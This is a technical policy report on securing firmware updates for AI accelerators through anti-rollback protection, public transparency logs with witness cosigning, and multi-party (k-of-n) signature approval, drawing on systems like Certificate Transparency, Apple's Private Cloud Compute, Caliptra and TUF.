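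Operators may already have passed this point during routine maintenance. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* includes GPU tray package 1.9.0, which appears to use the same numbering. However, NVIDIA's guide for these systems also has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade, so at least some of their components probably accept older images.

A system can refuse a firmware downgrade for reasons other than security. Starting with bundle 26.07.1 for the DGX B200, operators cannot roll back the firmware of the retimers, the chips that clean up signals between components. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation and says it happens even though the earlier bundles contain identical retimer firmware. An outsider who saw the refusal could easily mistake it for anti-rollback protection.

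AMD's documents also give mixed evidence of rollback protection. AMD says its firmware tool for Instinct accelerators, from the MI50 to the MI350, can update or roll back firmware to any supported version. The accelerators could still have a ratchet, because AMD could leave blocked versions off the supported list. AMD's release notes describe a system that blocked a downgrade of a firmware bundle but recorded no event, and AMD added a warning. Since version 5.19 in 2022, Linux has been able to show whether the security processor in an AMD CPU enforces rollback protection, according to kernel documentation hosted by OpenBMC. A similar public status indicator for accelerators would help buyers and verifiers.

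No published study seems to have tested the rollback protection of a current AI accelerator. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix reported a related attack, TEE.fail, on the processors beside the accelerator. They used physical access to extract attestation keys from servers that already had the latest firmware, so a higher minimum version would not have stopped them. With those keys, they could make AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs appear protected when they were not.

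An independent laboratory could partly test NVIDIA's anti-rollback protection without breaking any security. The company's guide for the DGX H100 and H200 lists nine earlier firmware releases. The laboratory could install the newest release on its own machine, try to install each earlier one, and record which components rejected it. The results would show operators how much of an update they could undo, but not whether an attacker could bypass the protection.

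## Public logs of firmware in deployed systems

Anti-rollback protection keeps old firmware off a chip, but it doesn't tell an operator whether its chips are getting the same firmware as everyone else's. A manufacturer under a secret order could sign a special image for one customer that no other customer would see. A transparency log makes such an image much harder to hide, because the manufacturer must record every release publicly. Browsers, phones and Apple's AI servers already use such logs, so there is more practical evidence about them than about rollback protection on accelerators.

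### How the proofs work

The log keeper, the organisation that runs the log, starts with a list of entries. For an AI chip, an entry could be *e* = (product, component, release, *v*, *H(m)*), where *v* is the security version number and *H(m)* is the hash of the firmware image. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (2025), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calls designing the entry the most important part of setting up a log, because people who check the log must be able to find the entries that concern them. If the log listed only hashes, an operator would not know which ones were for its chips.

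The log keeper then builds a Merkle tree:

1. It hashes each entry to produce a leaf.
2. It hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, is left.
3. It signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a checkpoint.

Changing any entry would change its leaf and every hash above it, including the root.

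An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, give an example with eight entries, where the proof for the last one consists of three hashes. If the entries are *e*₀ to *e*₇, those hashes are the neighbouring leaf *L*₆, the hash *N*₄₅ of the pair before it, and the hash *N*₀₋₃ of the first four entries. A chip that has received the entry and the proof calculates:

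1. *L*₇ = *H*(*e*₇)
2. *N*₆₇ = *H*(*L*₆, *L*₇)
3. *N*₄₋₇ = *H*(*N*₄₅, *N*₆₇)
4. root = *H*(*N*₀₋₃, *N*₄₋₇)

If the result matches the root in a validly signed checkpoint, the log contains the entry. Nobody can construct a proof for a missing entry without breaking the hash function.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of about one million (2²⁰) entries, the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The manufacturer could put the proof and the checkpoint in the same file as the update, and an operator could carry that file to a chip without internet access. Sigsum is a project that logs signatures on software releases. A developer noted on a Sigsum mailing list that the log has to be available when someone makes a release, but not when someone verifies it (Sigsum, 2025).

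A consistency proof shows that the log keeper has only added entries. Suppose the log in the example had four entries last month, so its root was *N*₀₋₃. The log keeper now supplies *N*₄₋₇, and anyone who saved the old root can check that *H*(*N*₀₋₃, *N*₄₋₇) equals the new root. If the log keeper had changed or removed any of the first four entries, the check would fail. For other log sizes, the proof needs a few more hashes.

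Neither proof shows that an image is the newest one for its chip, as Valsorda points out about his own log. An old, flawed image stays in the log forever with a valid proof, so chips would still need anti-rollback protection.

### Detecting a secret image, or refusing it

If people only check the log afterwards, a chip still runs any image with a valid signature. Someone can detect a secret release by finding an image, or an attested hash, that is missing from the log. By then the image may have been running for months, and a victim who doesn't check may never find out.

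A chip could instead refuse unlisted images. It would accept an image only if

Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, *s*) succeeds, *v* ≥ *c*, and the inclusion proof leads to a valid checkpoint.

The manufacturer would then have to publish an entry before the image could run anywhere. Certificate Transparency, the log system for websites, was designed from the start to lead to the refusal of anything unlogged. Browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, which a company called a certificate authority signs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) explains that browsers were eventually meant to reject unlogged certificates, "effectively forcing" the authorities to log them all. The Go programming language has a similar system for software. When its standard tool downloads a module, it always checks an inclusion proof first, according to Transparency.dev, a site for people who build logs.

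| System | What the log lists | Who checks | What happens to an unlisted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Website certificates | The browser, automatically | Major browsers reject it |
| Go Checksum Database | Software modules | The download tool, automatically | The tool rejects it |
| Pixel Binary Transparency | System images for Google's phones | The phone's owner, by hand | The phone can still run it; the owner's check fails |
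| Private Cloud Compute | Software for Apple's AI servers | The customer's device, automatically | The device sends the server no data |

With accelerators, the operator installs the firmware, so its server could check the proof that an image is in the log before passing the image to the chip. This would need a public log but no hardware changes, and it would protect the operator from a secret image. It would not satisfy a treaty verifier, because an operator could skip the check and install an unlisted image that the manufacturer had agreed to sign for it. The verifier could instead do what Apple's devices do and trust a chip only if the hash in its attestation report is in the log. H100s already report such hashes.

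A check inside the chip would bind both the operator and the manufacturer. In a chip like the H100, an update could probably add the check for firmware that other firmware loads, but not for the first program that the permanent boot code starts. The manufacturer could remove the check in a later release, but the chip would accept that release only if it was in the log.

### Keeping two versions of one log

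A dishonest log keeper could run two logs under the same name. The keeper would give a victim's chip a proof from log A, which contains the secret image, and show auditors log B, which does not. Each log would be consistent with its own past. Certificate logs have presented inconsistent versions several times.

Independent parties called witnesses prevent this by checking a log and countersigning its checkpoints. Each witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed, and signs a new one only after verifying a consistency proof between the two. The work is light enough for volunteers to do for free. Valsorda's log requires signatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys. Any two pairs drawn from the three have a witness in common, which would notice that logs A and B were inconsistent.

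Suppose that there are *n* witnesses, chips require signatures from *a* of them, and auditors require *b*. The two groups share at least *a* + *b* − *n* members. Valsorda warns that if users accept three signatures out of ten, auditors need to see eight, because 3 + 8 − 10 = 1. If as many as *f* witnesses might be dishonest, the overlap has to be larger than *f*, so

*a* + *b* > *n* + *f*.

If a log needs signatures from two of three witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough, in the worst case, for two conflicting logs to be accepted. The log keeper would show log A to one honest witness and log B to the other, and the dishonest witness would sign both.

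A simpler trick is to give auditors an old checkpoint so that they never see the latest entries. Valsorda's first version did not check for this, and he later recommended looking at the timestamps on the witnesses' signatures.

### Who could be a witness between rival states

The current witnesses could not yet support a treaty. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which trusted custodians look after. All 15 count as a single "reputational unit" because TrustFabric operates them. An earlier network, OmniWitness, followed several logs, including those of Sigsum, Sigstore (a software-signing service) and LVFS (which distributes firmware to Linux computers). Its participants struggled to keep their software and lists of logs up to date.

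More organisations are setting up witnesses, but slowly. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed staging witnesses run by Google's team, which was still preparing a production witness. In June, IPng Networks had testing and staging witnesses and was building a production witness.

Two rival states would each fear that the other controlled too many witnesses. Suppose there are ten witnesses, with three run by allies of the issuing state, three by allies of its rival and four by neutral organisations, and both chips and auditors require seven signatures. Any two groups of seven share at least four witnesses, so neither alliance could get two versions of the log signed without an outside witness signing both. If one alliance stopped signing, the other seven witnesses could still provide enough signatures. In general, if each alliance controls at most *f* of the *n* witnesses, the required number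 of signatures *k* must satisfy 2*k* > *n* + *f* and *k* ≤ *n* − *f*, which is possible only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1.

The harder part is finding four neutral organisations that both states trust and neither can pressure. Universities or network operators in third countries might serve as witnesses, since the role requires little money and no secret information. Witnesses do not judge what is in the log, so their job is much less political than an approver's. But if chips reject firmware that lacks enough witness signatures, witnesses can block a release as effectively as approvers can by ceasing to sign.

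Separate logs might avoid some of this bargaining. Birkholz and colleagues allow the same signed statement to go into several logs, each of which returns its own receipt. A manufacturer could enter each release in an American log and a Chinese one, and operators could check the receipt from the log they trusted. An operator that checks proofs on its own server could also run a witness and require that witness's signature. Operators do not have that choice if the chip has a fixed list of witnesses.

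### What certificate logs caught and what people missed

Certificate Transparency has by far the longest record, and its logs hold billions of certificates. Its best-known success came in September 2015, when Google discovered through the logs that Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said the certificate was a test. The logs later helped people find more improper certificates, and by late 2018 Google's Chrome browser had stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old system.

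Google claims in its *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* that Certificate Transparency has "greatly reduced" the number of improperly issued certificates. Google helped create the system and gives no figures there, but the Symantec case supports the claim. Symantec was a powerful company, and it lost most of its standing as a certificate authority partly because of evidence it could not delete.

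In another case, the victim missed certificates that the same system had logged. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public service, without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare had the most reason to watch the public logs, but it did not notice the certificates until September 2025 because it had not set up its alerts well enough. Most browsers did not trust Fina, which limited the danger.

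Logs have also had technical failures. IPng Networks retired one of its certificate logs because of a software bug. Browsers also accept a log's signed promise to add a certificate soon, so a dishonest log could make the promise and never add the certificate. Go's tool requires an inclusion proof instead.

A firmware log would be easier to watch than a certificate log in one respect, because even a large manufacturer might add only hundreds of entries a year. But Google knew at once that the certificate for google.com was wrong, because Google had not asked for it. An operator who sees a new entry for its chips has no similar way to recognize a harmful release, because its entry would look like all the others.

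### Google's phones and Apple's servers

Google started its log for Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). The log covers the Pixel 6 and later models, and each entry contains the name of a build and a hash that represents its system images. To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer and reads these two values. The owner then runs a program that looks for them in the log and prints "OK" or "FAILURE". Google says third parties continually check the log's consistency.

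Probably very few owners do this. The short version of the check also relies on values that the phone's software supplies, so a malicious system might return the hash of a harmless image. Google offers a longer procedure for people who want more confidence. An AI chip could avoid this weakness by reporting its hashes through remote attestation, as long as its attestation key stays secret.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) argues that the log helps even if someone steals a signing key, because the thief's images would not appear in it. In May 2026, Google also began logging its own Android apps and some parts of the operating system. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". Its examples of files that a company never meant to release include products of insider attacks and internal development builds.

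NVIDIA's withdrawn mining driver was a file of that kind. If graphics cards had refused drivers missing from the log, its release would have been harmless unless NVIDIA had also logged it by mistake. A company that automatically logged everything it signed would lose this protection.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the deployed system closest to a public firmware log for AI chips. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, on servers with processors that Apple designed. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the customer's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches a release in the log can read it. The log covers all the code that runs on the servers.

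Apple also publishes the software images, including the bootloader and the security processor's firmware in unencrypted form. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools for listing the releases, checking the log's consistency and downloading the images. According to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*, researchers can earn between $50,000 and $1 million for reporting flaws. A report from Apple (2026) includes Ernst & Young's examination of Apple's controls over server setup, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

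Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image, and the servers can use the release in the meantime. A surveillance function could therefore do a lot of damage before any outsider could examine it. Apple also makes the chips, owns the servers and runs the log, so its customers need protection from the company that operates the hardware. A foreign operator of NVIDIA chips needs protection from a manufacturer in another country, but the same proofs would work.

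The log was still part of the design in July 2026, when the website ConductAtlas (2026) saved a copy of Apple's security guide. The saved contents page also lists a chapter on settings that can change a server's behaviour while it is running. On an AI chip, such settings could activate a dormant function.

### A new standard for supply chains

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical rules for the internet, made the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues a standard in June 2026. The architecture extends the idea behind Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product, with firmware as one example. A manufacturer could log a statement that it released a firmware image, and a laboratory could log its own statement that it tested the same image.

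The standard requires each log to record its own admission rules as entries, so that auditors can see when the rules change. It also warns that a manufacturer could log only some of its statements, and advises users to reject any statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust.

Companies may need some time to adopt the standard. *SCITT Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how programs would communicate with such a log, was still a draft in May 2026.

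### From a listed hash to readable code

The IETF standard states that logging a statement proves only who made it, and that the statement may be false. This limitation is greater for firmware, because a hash contains no information about what the code does. An operator who knows that everyone received the same image still doesn't know whether it contains a function for shutting down everyone's chips.

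Reviewers who read the source code also need to know that the listed image came from it. A reproducible build lets outsiders confirm this:

1. The manufacturer publishes the source code, the exact version of the compiler and all its settings.
2. It removes anything that would vary from one build to the next, such as the time, the names of folders or the order in which the compiler reads files.
3. An outsider compiles the code and calculates the hash of the result, leaving out the manufacturer's signature, which nobody else can produce.
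4. If the hash is the same as the one in the log, the image came from the published code.

Reproducible builds work for large programs. Tor Browser, an anonymous web browser, has had them since 2013. The ArmoredWitness applies the method to hardware, with open-source circuits and code, reproducible builds, its own firmware log, and checks at every stage from the permanent boot code to the running program. But it is a small device that one team designed for this purpose, whereas an accelerator contains firmware from several companies, most of it secret.

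Apple publishes every image but only part of the source code, including the part that creates and checks attestations. Researchers can study the rest in compiled form, but this takes much longer and makes a well-hidden function easier to miss.

If a manufacturer will not publish its code, trusted reviewers could read it confidentially. Britain tried this with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the source code of equipment used in British networks. They found many real flaws over years of review, but in 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that, because of problems with Huawei's build process, they could not be fully sure that the code they had read was the code in the equipment.

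An agreement on AI chips could avoid that failure by requiring a reproducible build inside the review centre. For encrypted firmware, the log would need to list the hash of the decrypted image, so that reviewers and the chip could both calculate it. Reviewers from each state could then log their conclusions separately. Reading the code would remain the weak point, because a state could disguise a backdoor as an ordinary mistake, and reviewers can miss many of those. MacDonald and colleagues found dozens of previously unknown bugs in open security projects.

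### Objections to relying on a log

One objection is that an issuing state does not need secrecy. It could pass a law requiring a shutdown function, and the manufacturer could log the update like any other. Sony announced its change to the PlayStation in advance, and most owners could do little about it.

A log can't stop this, but it can give operators time. Chips could require an image to have been in the log for, say, 30 days. They could check this without a clock if the update came with two checkpoints, one that already contains the image and another that the witnesses signed at least 30 days later. During the wait, operators could examine the image, protest or look for other suppliers. Security patches would also have to wait, and an exception for urgent ones would be the obvious route for an abusive update. The rule therefore seems better suited to new functions than to fixes, if reviewers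 can tell them apart.

Another objection is that a gag order can forbid a manufacturer to tell its customers about an update. If chips reject firmware images that aren't in the public log, the manufacturer can obey the order but must still log the update, and nobody can delete that entry unnoticed. Under this rule, the special software the FBI wanted for the San Bernardino iPhone would have needed a public entry. Transparency.dev's *Key Transparency offers tamper-evident key discovery* claims a similar benefit for encrypted messaging, where a log can reduce the impact of "legal demands for surveillance".

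A public log protects best against an image made for one customer, because the extra entry would attract attention. A state could respond by ordering the manufacturer to put the function in a routine release for everyone and activate it only on certain chips. The entry would then look normal, but thousands of operators would have the image, and any of them might find the function. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* makes the general point that secret misuse is riskier if every signed statement has to be public. The state could also order the log keeper to maintain two versions of the log, which would work if the state controlled enough of the witnesses.

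Companies also worry that publishing firmware would help attackers. The objection is stronger for governance-enabled accelerators than for phones, because some attackers would be operators trying to disable a licence check. Faster methods of finding bugs help these operators as much as they help reviewers.

The log itself reveals little, however, because it needs only hashes. The IETF standard lets companies submit a hash in place of a sensitive document. An entry might tell attackers that a fix is coming, but they would learn that from the release anyway. Publishing the code is a separate step, and a manufacturer could wait until most customers had installed a patch or share the code only with confidential reviewers. Keeping the code secret also offers little protection from a rival state, which can buy the chips, take them apart and pay experts to study the firmware for years. Smaller operators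 could not afford that, so secrecy would mostly hinder those least able to check the code themselves.

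## Deployed systems in which several parties must approve an update

Operators can see from a public log that a firmware image exists, but the manufacturer still decides whether to release it. Under k-of-n approval, at least *k* of the *n* approvers must agree to an update. If the manufacturer is one of them, an issuing state that orders it to sign an abusive update still needs *k* − 1 other signatures. Engineers already use such rules for server chips, software repositories and the internet's naming system.

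### Three ways to combine approvals

In the simplest method, the chip counts separate signatures. Each approver has its own key pair, and the update file carries all the signatures, so anyone with the file can see who signed. The chip can store just a hash of the list of public keys if the keys themselves come with the update.

A threshold signature splits one signing key among the approvers instead. In the usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, the key *sk* is the constant term of a random polynomial. For 3-of-5 approval the polynomial is

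*f*(*x*) = *sk* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²,

and approver *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). Any three shares determine the curve and therefore *f*(0) = *sk*, while two shares reveal nothing about it. In a threshold signing protocol, the approvers compute a signature from their shares without ever assembling *sk* in one place. The chip receives one ordinary signature, so existing secure boot code could check it. However, the operator cannot tell which approvers took part, or even whether there was more than one. A manufacturer that had secretly kept a copy of the whole key could sign alone.

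Collective signing merges many signatures into one but records who took part. *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* describes such a system, CoSi, in which each signer *i* has a secret key *xᵢ* and a public key *Xᵢ* = *G*^*xᵢ*. *G* is a public number-like object that is easy to raise to a power, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the result to the power. To sign a statement *S*:

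1. Each signer picks a random secret *vᵢ* and sends *Vᵢ* = *G*^*vᵢ* to a leader.
2. The leader multiplies these values to get *V*, computes *c* = *H*(*V*, *S*) and sends *c* back.
3. Each signer returns *rᵢ* = *vᵢ* − *cxᵢ*.
4. The leader adds the replies to get *r*. The signature is (*c*, *r*), with a note of any missing signers.

To verify the signature, the chip multiplies the participating signers' public keys to get *X*, then calculates *G*^*r* · *X*^*c*. The parts containing the secret keys cancel, which leaves *V*, and the chip checks that *H*(*V*, *S*) equals *c*.

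The last party to submit a public key could cheat by submitting *G*^*x* · *Xⱼ*⁻¹, which would cancel signer *j*'s key in the product and let the cheater sign for both of them. CoSi therefore makes every signer prove that it knows the private key matching its public key, and rival states would need to insist on the same proof.

In *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2018), Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, including Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, found serious problems in CoSi and several similar schemes. *Achieving Maximum Efficiency in Schnorr-based Multi-signature and Applications in Blockchain* (2023) explains that the attack on these schemes lets an attacker forge a signature on any message, and describes later schemes, such as MuSig2, that resist it.

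### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could break CoSi's signatures and most others in use today. The main standard for replacing them is ML-DSA, which NIST published in 2024 as FIPS 204. Chips that count separate signatures could adopt it directly. At its highest security level, a public key is 2,592 bytes and a signature is 4,627 bytes, so five keys and three signatures would add only about 27 kB to an update.

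Splitting an ML-DSA key is harder because the scheme relies on small secret numbers, while the multipliers that recombine Shamir shares are large. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), one earlier approach keeps the multipliers small but is practical for at most six signers. Another hides them under random noise, but its signatures grow to about 17 kB, five times the normal size, and no longer fit the standard format.

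*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) presents a threshold version of ML-DSA for any number of signers, producing signatures that unmodified ML-DSA verifiers accept. It also proves that an attacker can recover the key in any scheme of this type after about 2³⁰ (roughly a billion) signatures, which would take a manufacturer signing 1,000 images a year about a million years to produce. A more relevant concern is that the paper's main security figure, over 105 bits, applies to outside observers. Rival states acting as approvers would be insiders, for whom the paper gives separate limits. Both papers are preprints from early 2026, and NIST does not seem to have standardised a threshold version of ML-DSA.

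| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature | Collective signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | A hash of the list of public keys, and *k* | One public key or its hash | The public keys or a hash of the list, and a rule for how many must sign |
| Whether signers are visible | Yes | No | Yes |
| How to replace a signer | Change the list on every chip | Issue new shares of the same key; enough former holders could still sign if they kept their old shares | Change the list on every chip |
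| Quantum resistance | Available now | Preprints | No standard scheme |

Separate signatures seem the best choice for a handful of approvers who distrust one another. The main advantage of the other methods is compactness, which matters little with five signers, and separate signatures let each state see what the others approved. However, they cannot prove that a state did not sign a given update. Petrie and Aarne point out that this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device holding that state's key.

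### What the published pseudocode checks

Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for counting separate signatures. The function receives a firmware image, a list of signatures labelled with signer IDs, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number *k*. It works as follows:

1. It calculates one SHA-256 hash of the whole image.
2. It skips any signature whose ID is not in the table, or whose ID it has already counted.
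3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that signer's public key, and adds the ID to a set if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the image as soon as the set contains *k* IDs, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

The set of IDs prevents a mistake that programmers have made. GitHub's *Incorrect threshold signature computation in TUF* (2020) reports that a widely used update program counted several signatures from the same key separately, so anyone with one valid key could reach the threshold alone. NIST's *CVE-2020-15093 Detail* records a similar error in another program, and the maintainers fixed both errors.

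The pseudocode still has a narrower version of this gap, because it checks for duplicate IDs but not duplicate keys. An advisory on Ecosyste.ms describes a third program that counted one signer twice if the table listed the same key under two IDs. An attacker would first have to get such a table approved, so the advisory rates the severity as low. A chip could close the gap by also rejecting duplicate keys.

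A real device would need several further checks, which Petrie and Aarne's short example leaves out:

- The security version number. Three valid signatures on an old, flawed image would still satisfy the function, so the chip must also require *v* ≥ *c*.
- An expiry date. Otherwise, an operator could keep an approved image for years and install it after the approvers had changed their minds. A chip without a trustworthy clock would need another way to measure time, such as counting cycles.
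- The class of device. An image approved for one model or region might otherwise run on another. OpenTitan's *Manifest Format* includes fields that restrict an image to particular device IDs, manufacturing states and stages of the product's life. Uptane, a standard for updating cars, has one identifier for a model of component and another for each individual unit.
- The purpose of the signature. A laboratory might sign an image's hash to confirm that it had received or tested the image, and the function would count this as approval. An older version of OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes separate types of key for testing, development and production.

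Approvers could cover all four by signing a statement instead of the bare image hash:

*H*(purpose, device class, *v*, expiry date, *H(m)*).

The function also accepts the table and the value of *k* without checking them. An attacker who could set *k* to 1 would need only one signature, so the chip has to keep the table and *k* in protected memory or check them against fuses.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for updates to the whole system but a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. Changing the approval rule itself is the most sensitive update. Without a higher threshold for it, three members of a 3-of-5 group could remove the other two and then act as they liked. The chip would also have to determine the type of each update itself, because someone could label a complete replacement as a change of settings.

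### How much protection five approvers add

Suppose that each approver's key has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period, and that each approver is unavailable 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least three of five keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The same formula, with 10% in place of 5%, gives the chance that at least three approvers are unavailable and an update stalls.

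| Rule | Attacker can approve an update | Legitimate update stalls |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 10% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why designers often choose a middle threshold. Requiring three of five signatures makes both forgery and delay less likely than relying on a single signer. If all five must sign, forgery becomes extremely unlikely but delays are frequent.

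The calculation no longer holds if the approvers are not independent. Suppose three of the five are close allies who always act together, so that compromising one compromises all three. The 3-of-5 rule then fails in 5% of cases and stalls in 10%, the same as a single signer. Requiring four signatures would cut failures to about 0.5%, because an attacker would also need a signature from outside the alliance, but updates would stall in about 11% of cases. The threshold therefore has to be larger than the largest group of approvers likely to act together.

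Allied states have many reasons to act as one, since they share intelligence, help enforce each other's court orders and depend on each other for defence. Their agencies may also buy the same security hardware. For decades, the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly owned Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. If approvers kept their separate keys in devices from one such supplier, all the keys could be compromised at once.

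In March 2022, thieves stole over $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network that required five of nine signatures to release funds. One company, Sky Mavis, held the keys for four of the signatures. A separate organisation held the key for a fifth, but it had once let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf and never withdrew the permission. By breaking into Sky Mavis, the thieves therefore got all five signatures they needed.

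### Vendor and owner signatures in Caliptra

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust whose bugs MacDonald and colleagues studied, is the most relevant hardware for joint approval because companies can build it into data-centre chips. The chip vendor signs its firmware, and the owner's signature can also be required. The specification from CHIPS Alliance, which maintains Caliptra, refers to "dual signature verification of equal imposition". If the owner enforces its signature, approval is 2-of-2, so a vendor under a secret order could not change Caliptra's firmware alone.

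According to CHIPS Alliance's documentation, the boot code hashes the vendor's public keys and compares the result with a value stored in fuses. If they differ, the chip does not start. The fused value is 48 bytes long, however many keys it covers. Version 1.1 uses it for four conventional keys and 32 quantum-resistant ones, and has further fuses for revoking individual keys and a separate hash for the owner's keys. A 2025 CHIPS Alliance presentation also lists support for ML-DSA.

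This design would let a manufacturer give a chip a list of approvers almost as easily as a single key, but the list would be hard to extend. Fuses can retire a key already on the list, but adding a new key would change the hash. States could therefore leave the arrangement but not join it later, unless designers had reserved spare keys or let existing approvers authorise a second list.

OpenTitan also distinguishes between the "Silicon Creator", which never changes, and the "Silicon Owner", which can change, according to documentation hosted by Open Se Cura. An approval rule based on ownership would suit exported chips that change hands. It would also let the issuing state, or a smuggler, gain an owner's powers by obtaining the chips and completing a transfer.

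Caliptra's owner signature covers only firmware that Caliptra checks. An accelerator has other control processors, and the owner gains little control over them if they accept the manufacturer's signature alone.

### Thresholds in software repositories

The Update Framework is a specification for distributing software safely even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. It divides signing among roles. The root role specifies the keys for all the others, the targets role approves files, a third role confirms which files belong together, and a fourth confirms that the information is recent. Each role can require signatures from several keys. The root keys stay offline, while an automated system can use the least powerful keys every day.

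If a thief steals fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining key holders can replace the stolen keys through a normal update. If the thief reaches the threshold, the specification advises assuming that attackers have taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". AI chips would have the same problem if their approvers lost control of *k* keys, but replacing a chip costs far more than reinstalling software.

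Administrators set very different thresholds for how many key holders must sign a change. Sigstore, the software-signing service, started with five root-key holders, three of whom had to sign. Repository Service for TUF's *Signing Keys* gives an example in which all five key holders attend the first ceremony but only two need to sign later changes. For another product, *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold* lists default thresholds of two for production files and one for the root.

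That last combination is weaker than it looks because the root role decides which keys can approve files. Someone with one root key could name new production keys and get round the requirement for two signatures. Any k-of-n rule has this weakness if fewer than k signatures are enough to change it.

### ICANN's key ceremonies

The Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, depends on signatures that lead back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of this key in tamper-resistant modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Since 2010 it has used the key in public ceremonies, normally held four times a year, which anyone can watch online.

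Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community in various countries, and at least three must take part before staff can activate the module. Staff activate it with smart cards that ICANN keeps in locked boxes, and the volunteers hold the keys to those boxes. In the original arrangement, another seven volunteers held parts of a recovery key, and ICANN needed five of them to restore a backup.

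Two problems in 2020 showed that physical safeguards can cause delays. In February, a faulty lock on a safe postponed a ceremony by several days. In April, the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling, so they sent their keys to the site and took part remotely. To reduce the risk of further disruption, the participants produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

Replacing the root key took even longer. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it for a year after finding signs that many systems were not ready to trust the new key. AI chips in disconnected data centres could also be unready to trust a new list of approvers.

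ICANN has shown that a dispersed group can control a valuable key for years, but the arrangement would not satisfy rival states. The volunteers do not sign separately, so users see one signature from one key. Both sites are in the United States, where a court or government agency could try to take control of the equipment regardless of the volunteers' nationalities.

### Experiments with thousands of witnesses

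In tests of CoSi, 8,000 simulated witnesses produced a joint signature in about two seconds with network delays of 200 milliseconds. Other tests used up to 33,000 witnesses. Older methods based on secret sharing became very resource-intensive beyond about 16 participants, and collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256. A group of five or ten states would be well below the limit for separate signatures.

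A CoSi signature usually takes less than 100 bytes. In the worst case, it takes about 2*K* + *W*/8 bytes, where *K* is the length of a secret key in bytes and *W* is the number of witnesses, because the signature records which witnesses were absent. With 32-byte keys and 8,000 witnesses, that is a little over 1 kB. The chip would also need 256 kB to store the witnesses' public keys. Alternatively, it could store only a hash of the list of keys, but the signatures would then be longer.

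Most CoSi witnesses would check little more than log witnesses do. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) added checks of the software itself. At least a set number of developers must sign the source code. Independent servers then compile it, compare the result with the proposed release and sign collectively only if the two are identical. A company with secret code could show it only to servers whose operators had signed confidentiality agreements.

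The researchers tested groups of 7, 31 and 127 servers, all simulated on one machine. Each server needed 5 to 30 minutes of processor time per package, nearly all of it for compiling. They measured the builds on four servers and extrapolated to the larger groups. Even so, the results suggest that checking every firmware release this way would take a manageable amount of computing.

The builds were less reliable. Of 127 packages from the Linux distribution Debian, 20 compiled to a binary that differed from the published one, including 8 of the 27 packages that every Debian system requires. Nikitin and colleagues drew the other 100 from two sets of packages that were supposed to be reproducible. If approvers had the same trouble with AI-chip firmware, they would often have to block a harmless release or sign one they had not verified. A manufacturer would probably have to make its builds reproducible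 before joint approval began.

Nikitin and colleagues also tried to protect developers from coercion. Even if a state forced enough of them to sign a backdoored release, the servers would record it publicly before any user's computer accepted it. However, the servers might not detect the backdoor, because the release's source code would compile correctly.

### Consent by whoever holds the device

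Some phones require the user as well as the manufacturer to approve certain firmware updates. Since the Pixel 2 in 2017, Google has designed the security chip in its phones to refuse new firmware until the user enters the correct passcode. Someone can still force an update, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this destroys the secrets needed to read the user's data. Google introduced the rule partly to protect users from its own staff and from anyone who might coerce those staff.

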